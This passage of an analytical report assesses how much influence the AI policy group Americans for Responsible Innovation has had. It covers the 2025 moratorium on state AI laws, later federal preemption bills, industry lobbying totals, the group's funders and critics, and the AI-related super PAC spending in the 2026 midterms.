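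Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the coalition-building and campaigning of Encode, ARI, LawAI and others. This assessment is useful because it comes from outside ARI, but it is one journalist's judgment and doesn't separate ARI's contribution from that of the other groups. The article also calls the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and its author thinks a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

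The Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists who spoke to Nguyen gave all the credit to Bannon and Davis. Van Beek, whose organization had lobbied against the ban, agreed that events "basically went down the way" the two men described. He had reason to claim more credit for groups like his and ARI, so his account deserves weight. But Blackburn's spokeswoman disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator.

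The moratorium's defeat also had causes that had little to do with either camp. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress. Because of the Byrd Rule, the national prohibition had already become a grant condition that rich states could refuse. Political scientist Baobao Zhang thought the administration may have given up the ban to get the rest of the bill passed by July 4, according to Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs in on the AI Moratorium Defeat*.

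Even Blackburn's vote may not have been decisive. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican rebels. Johnson, Hawley, Paul and Collins would have made four without her, although Collins signed on only after Blackburn had switched. If the Senate had kept the ban, the House would have had to vote again on the bill, which it had first passed by one vote, and Greene was now promising to oppose it. Van Beek expected Greene to face "unbelievable pressure" to give in.

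The ban probably would have become law if nobody had organized against it. ARI's claim is reasonable if "other advocacy organizations" includes Davis's group, the Article III Project, and the phrase is broad enough to do so. For ARI alone, the evidence supports only a claim that it contributed. Encode and Common Sense co-organized the letters, Demand Progress separately assembled more than 140 groups, and LawAI supplied the analysis of the compromise. Without ARI, Blackburn would still have faced most of the pressure on her that Monday.

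ARI initially claimed a smaller role. On the day of the vote, MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that ARI had "helped to organize" the two coalitions, and Carson attributed the defeat largely to the number of popular laws the ban threatened. The claim that ARI "led the campaign" appeared later.

### The case for one standard, and ARI's terms

Supporters of preemption make a serious case that differing state laws are hard to comply with, since a developer usually offers the same model in every state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Large companies can pay lawyers to keep up, but start-ups may not be able to. GW Regulatory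 Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) adds that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework.

Critics reply that state laws differ but don't conflict, so a company can usually obey all of them by following the strictest. They are right, but the strictest state then sets policy for people who can't vote there. That principle is a more persuasive argument for preemption than the industry's numbers. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

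The 2025 moratorium fit this argument poorly because it contained no national standard. When Congress overrode state rules on food labels in 1990 and on trucking in 1994, it put federal rules in their place. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the moratorium in the House, had said in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

ARI does not oppose all preemption. In June 2025 Carson saw room to debate overriding "a targeted set" of state laws as part of a federal framework. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he told Cruz's committee that Congress should preempt state laws only if it puts a genuine federal replacement in place. He suggested independent safety audits, mandatory insurance and liability standards that agencies could update. As a warning, he cited Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Congress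 granted that protection to a young industry and has struggled to revise it since.

In practice, ARI sets demanding conditions for overriding stricter state laws. It has described federal rules that might justify doing so, but its August 2026 plan would leave those laws in force, and it has yet to endorse a bill that would override them.

### The attempts since July 2025

Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 2, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but said they were looking at others, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. More than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress against the idea, as had unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, celebrated the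 result but did not claim that ARI had organized any of these letters. ARI was part of this opposition, but the public evidence for its contribution is weaker than for the July defeat of the moratorium.

Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some BEAD funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, reviving a form of pressure Cruz had tried to apply. ARI's coalitions were built to move legislators and had less influence over an order that needed no vote. ARI publicized a letter of March 3, 2026, in which 51 Republican state legislators asked the White House to let states lead, but the order stayed in place. Many states ignored the warning and by June were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

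On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Carson called its framework "an abdication of responsibility" in an op-ed, which Rocco summarized in *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids*. Carson argued that the framework broke Trump's promise to protect children, creators and communities while freezing the states' work.

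The next proposal was bipartisan, and ARI fought it harder. On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years and given the federal AI testing center a basis in law and the task of writing voluntary standards. Carson called preempting the states a "generational mistake". ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. It also worked with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and others to gather thousands of petitions from the state's voters.

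On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress to oppose the draft. ARI's role in the letter is unusually well documented. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from lead signatory Senator Michael Moore, states that the group organized and wrote the letter "in partnership with" ARI. The other lead signatory, Louis Blessing of Ohio, had spoken at ARI's press conference a year earlier, so ARI was maintaining a network it could call on again.

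In July the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI responded more mildly, welcoming a mechanism that would let the government halt a model's deployment but questioning leaving the initial decision to the companies.

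On November 19, Trahan announced that the bill would set a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. This is close to what ARI had proposed in August, and Trahan was the legislator ARI had pressed hardest. This sequence makes it plausible that ARI contributed to the change, but ARI was not her only critic. The presidents of two national unions had given the June draft a "hard no", and Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which left Trahan with less need to compromise. She has not said that ARI changed her mind, and she has yet to release the bill's full text.

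*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile discussing a different bargain. The bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. It is much closer than the 2025 moratorium to the exchange Carson had described to Cruz's committee. ARI has an obvious way into the talks through Calidas, Klobuchar's former chief of staff, but no documented role in them.

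By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. The bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, though Trump's executive order will not. Supporters of a single standard will then have to persuade Democratic majorities.

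## How journalists, allies and opponents judge ARI against industry lobbying

ARI has far less money for lobbying than the companies it wants to regulate. Six of the biggest technology and AI companies spent nearly $19 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026. The figures below come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), in which Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, analyzed federal filings.

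| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

ARI reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024. Its spending has grown since then, and Legis1 estimates that it has spent $2.81 million in total since April 2024. That estimate is probably too high, but it is still less than half of what Meta spent in that quarter alone.

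### What the totals leave out

Companies lobby on many issues besides AI rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy infrastructure, and OpenAI's on copyright and cloud computing. Anthropic was also dealing with export controls that the Commerce Department had imposed on it in June, and its models had gone offline. Companies don't have to break down their spending by topic, so outsiders don't know how much went to lobbying on the laws ARI cares about. The totals also vary by source. Axios gives $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, and these figures may differ from Issue One's because Issue One included more of the companies' subsidiaries.

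Counts of lobbyists have a similar weakness. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, but that total treats someone who raised AI in a single meeting the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Its more useful finding is that companies and their trade associations made up 91 of the 100 organizations with the most AI lobbyists. Public Citizen is a consumer group that has campaigned alongside ARI, but anyone can check its count against the lobbying filings.

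The companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and AI safety standards, and it has given $20 million to a political group that ARI's president, Brad Carson, co-founded. Nvidia sells the chips that ARI wants to keep out of China. Meta and Google supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, as ARI did. The $19 million therefore overstates the opposition ARI faces on any one bill, though ARI would still be badly outspent even if only a tenth of that money went to fighting its positions.

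### What reporters have made of ARI

Early coverage, written before ARI had a record to judge, was mostly about its origins. In October 2023 Matsakis placed it among several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that directs giving by estimated impact and had made preventing an AI catastrophe a priority. ARI's co-founder Eric Gastfriend had helped start a student group for the movement at Harvard. Matsakis thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside this circle, but she named two other groups, not ARI, when she made that point.

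In 2024 Politico reported that industry lobbyists were gaining an advantage over advocates of AI safety. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign, with Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to persuade Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. Representative Ted Lieu, who had earlier said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later championed the moratorium on state AI laws, called licensing advanced models "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

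The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* (2026) attributes to IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, the explanation that the safety lobby had fewer ties in Washington and knew less about how the city worked. Padilla has good reason to promote his own side's skill, but ARI seems to have seen the same weakness, since it spent so much of its 2024 budget on former congressional staff and outside firms. The industry's advantage with Lieu did not last. In July 2026 he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which ARI supports, although two years of rapid progress in AI may explain his change better than lobbying does.

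Since the moratorium fight, reporters have quoted ARI often but seldom assessed it. The main exception is Transformer, which named ARI among the groups whose organizing may have changed Senator Marsha Blackburn's mind. Roll Call's early 2026 profile of Carson is more typical. It covers his career, his worries about AI and his view that congressional staff are "a very important audience" for his work, but includes no outside opinion on whether he reaches them. Such articles are good evidence that reporters consider Carson worth calling, but little evidence that senators do.

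### Allies who are also funders

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* says ARI is "proud to be recommended for giving by Founders Pledge", an organization that helps entrepreneurs give part of their wealth to charity. Founders Pledge has published little reasoning for this endorsement, and what it has published concerns ARI's affiliated charity, CRI. *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, Founders Pledge's list of organizations it has vetted and funded, credits CRI in one sentence with policy research, coalition-building and education that help turn ideas about AI governance into policies for Congress, but cites no results. Because CRI must limit its lobbying, approval of CRI is weak evidence of how well ARI lobbies.

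Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommended funding four organizations, but not ARI or CRI. One of the four was the Institute for Law & AI, whose analysis gave opponents of the moratorium their best argument against Blackburn's compromise. Founders Pledge was still evaluating other groups and hoped to recommend more, so the omission doesn't mean it had decided against ARI.

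The foundation Open Philanthropy gave a larger endorsement, recommending $3 million over two years for ARI and the same amount for CRI. Spread evenly over the two years, ARI's grant would have covered more than half of its 2024 spending. The grant may also account for most of the $3.1 million in unpaid pledges on ARI's 2024 tax return. Open Philanthropy's short public descriptions of the two grants don't discuss results either, but it presumably examined both organizations closely before committing $6 million. Funding them also gives it an interest in their success, so its later praise would need to be discounted.

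On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where members of the movement discuss where to donate, the debate is largely about whether lobbying should get more money at all. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) ranks AI policy and advocacy first, on the grounds that AI whose goals conflict with ours is the biggest threat to humanity's survival. Supporters argue that research on good laws achieves little if nobody takes it to Congress. Skeptics reply that bad lobbying can turn an issue partisan or lock in a flawed law, whereas bad research only wastes money.

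Forum contributors have praised ARI for building the largest team in the field and combining political experience with its own research. Some still prefer to donate elsewhere, because ARI has large grants and needs small donations less. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied openly for licensing advanced AI, shut down in 2025 for lack of money. ARI's broader, milder agenda has proved easier to fund, an achievement that reflects donors' opinions more than legislators'.

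The most useful praise from partners concerns specific work. The state legislators who wrote to Congress in June 2026 credited ARI with helping to organize and write their letter. As ARI's partners, they had reason to be gracious, but they had also seen the work themselves.

### The charge that donors manufacture distrust

David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, made the best-known attack on ARI's side of the debate in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups supposedly given more than $1 billion by a few billionaires to spread fear. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a small circle that included Facebook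 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried. She called Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. As Roytburg reports it, the charge is against the wider movement and does not single out ARI.

The part about money applies fairly well to ARI. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder, and critics can reasonably ask whether ARI would take a position its largest donors disliked.

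The part about public opinion fits ARI badly, because its 2024 advertising budget was too small to shift public opinion. Sacks's evidence was a survey in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of American donors' money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that leaders of both parties shared its view of the risks.

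*The Influence Machine* cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Quinnipiac runs its own polls, so neither ARI nor the industry chose the question. The result supports ARI's claim that the public is worried, but the question was about harm, so it doesn't show support for any particular law. It also doesn't show where the worry came from. The industry was also trying to shape opinion. A nonprofit with ties to its largest super PAC was behind an offer to pay lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video about China and AI, without telling viewers who was paying.

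Sacks's charge is also weak evidence that ARI has influence, because he had a reason to exaggerate. Lawmakers could more easily ignore the public's distrust of AI if they believed a few donors had created it.

Think tanks that favor lighter regulation have also criticized the movement more than ARI itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, which Daniel Castro wrote after the 2026 midterms, warns against an alliance of the populist left and right. Castro expects this alliance to seek pauses in AI development, bans on new data centers and broad safety rules that together would hold back American companies. ARI does build coalitions of left and right, but its August 2026 plan would regulate only a handful of developers. Castro's objection applies to ARI's mandatory rules but not to everything it wants, since he would increase support for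 the federal AI testing center, which ARI also backs. Earlier critics such as Neil Chilson and Dean Ball likewise focused on a vote or a bill rather than on ARI. If ARI had obviously led its side, its opponents would probably have attacked it by name more often.

ARI answers suspicions about its funding by pointing to its ban on corporate and foreign money. It also says it was founded partly to give policymakers expertise from people with no financial stake in the industry. It fears regulatory capture, in which an industry dominates the agency meant to regulate it. These points are a good answer to worries about corporate influence, but Sacks was complaining about philanthropists, and outsiders have to take ARI's word that it is independent of them.

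Carson has a better answer to the related suspicion that ARI talks about children and jobs to win support for more speculative fears. He told Roll Call that the two kinds of harm are connected, because institutions that AI has already weakened will be harder to use against AI systems that escape human control. Even readers who doubt this theory can accept that he believes it.

### Public First Action and the industry's super PACs

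Public First Action, Carson's other organization, complicates ARI's claim to be free of corporate money. Carson founded it in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, to support candidates who favor AI safeguards and limits on chip sales to China. They hoped to raise $50 million for it and two super PACs, one for each party. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

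Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit like ARI, but the two are legally separate and hold their own funds. ARI's ban on corporate gifts doesn't bind Public First Action, so Anthropic could give it $20 million without ARI breaking its own rule. According to *The Influence Machine*, Anthropic specified that its gift "cannot be used to influence federal elections". Even so, the gift can free up unrestricted money for campaigns by paying for other work. Public First Action has also passed on to super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it has not named, although it lists transparency among its main AI policy issues.

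Carson leads ARI and also helped found a group backed by an AI company, so "no corporate money" accurately describes ARI but not all of his political work. None of this shows that Anthropic influences ARI.

Public First's main rival is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard overriding state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and had raised over $140 million in contributions and commitments by the following spring. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First's own projects included a $15 million campaign to win over conservatives, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *AI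 watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

### The 2026 midterms

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. He ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. At one point that spring, Leading the Future had spent $4.4 million against him, while his supporters on the safety side had spent about $600,000. By the end, according to Stan, Public First had spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

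Before the general election, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By late October, Leading the Future had spent just $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

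Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million, their most on any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But a Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, found that most of the Republicans supported by either Leading the Future's or Public First's network had lost.

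Win rates can mislead here because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving to candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with crypto and AI super PAC money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. This count is of limited use for judging Carson's group because it combines the two industries, and crypto accounted for about two thirds of the spending.

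ARI can't simply take credit for any of these results. Public First is a separate organization, and even its effect is hard to detect in an election that favored Democrats almost everywhere. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. With a swing that large, many candidates would have won whatever their views on AI.

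Where AI did matter, the most likely reason was anger about data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that this anger had helped shape important races, and on the same day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so legislators who defy it still have some reason to worry about the next election. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.
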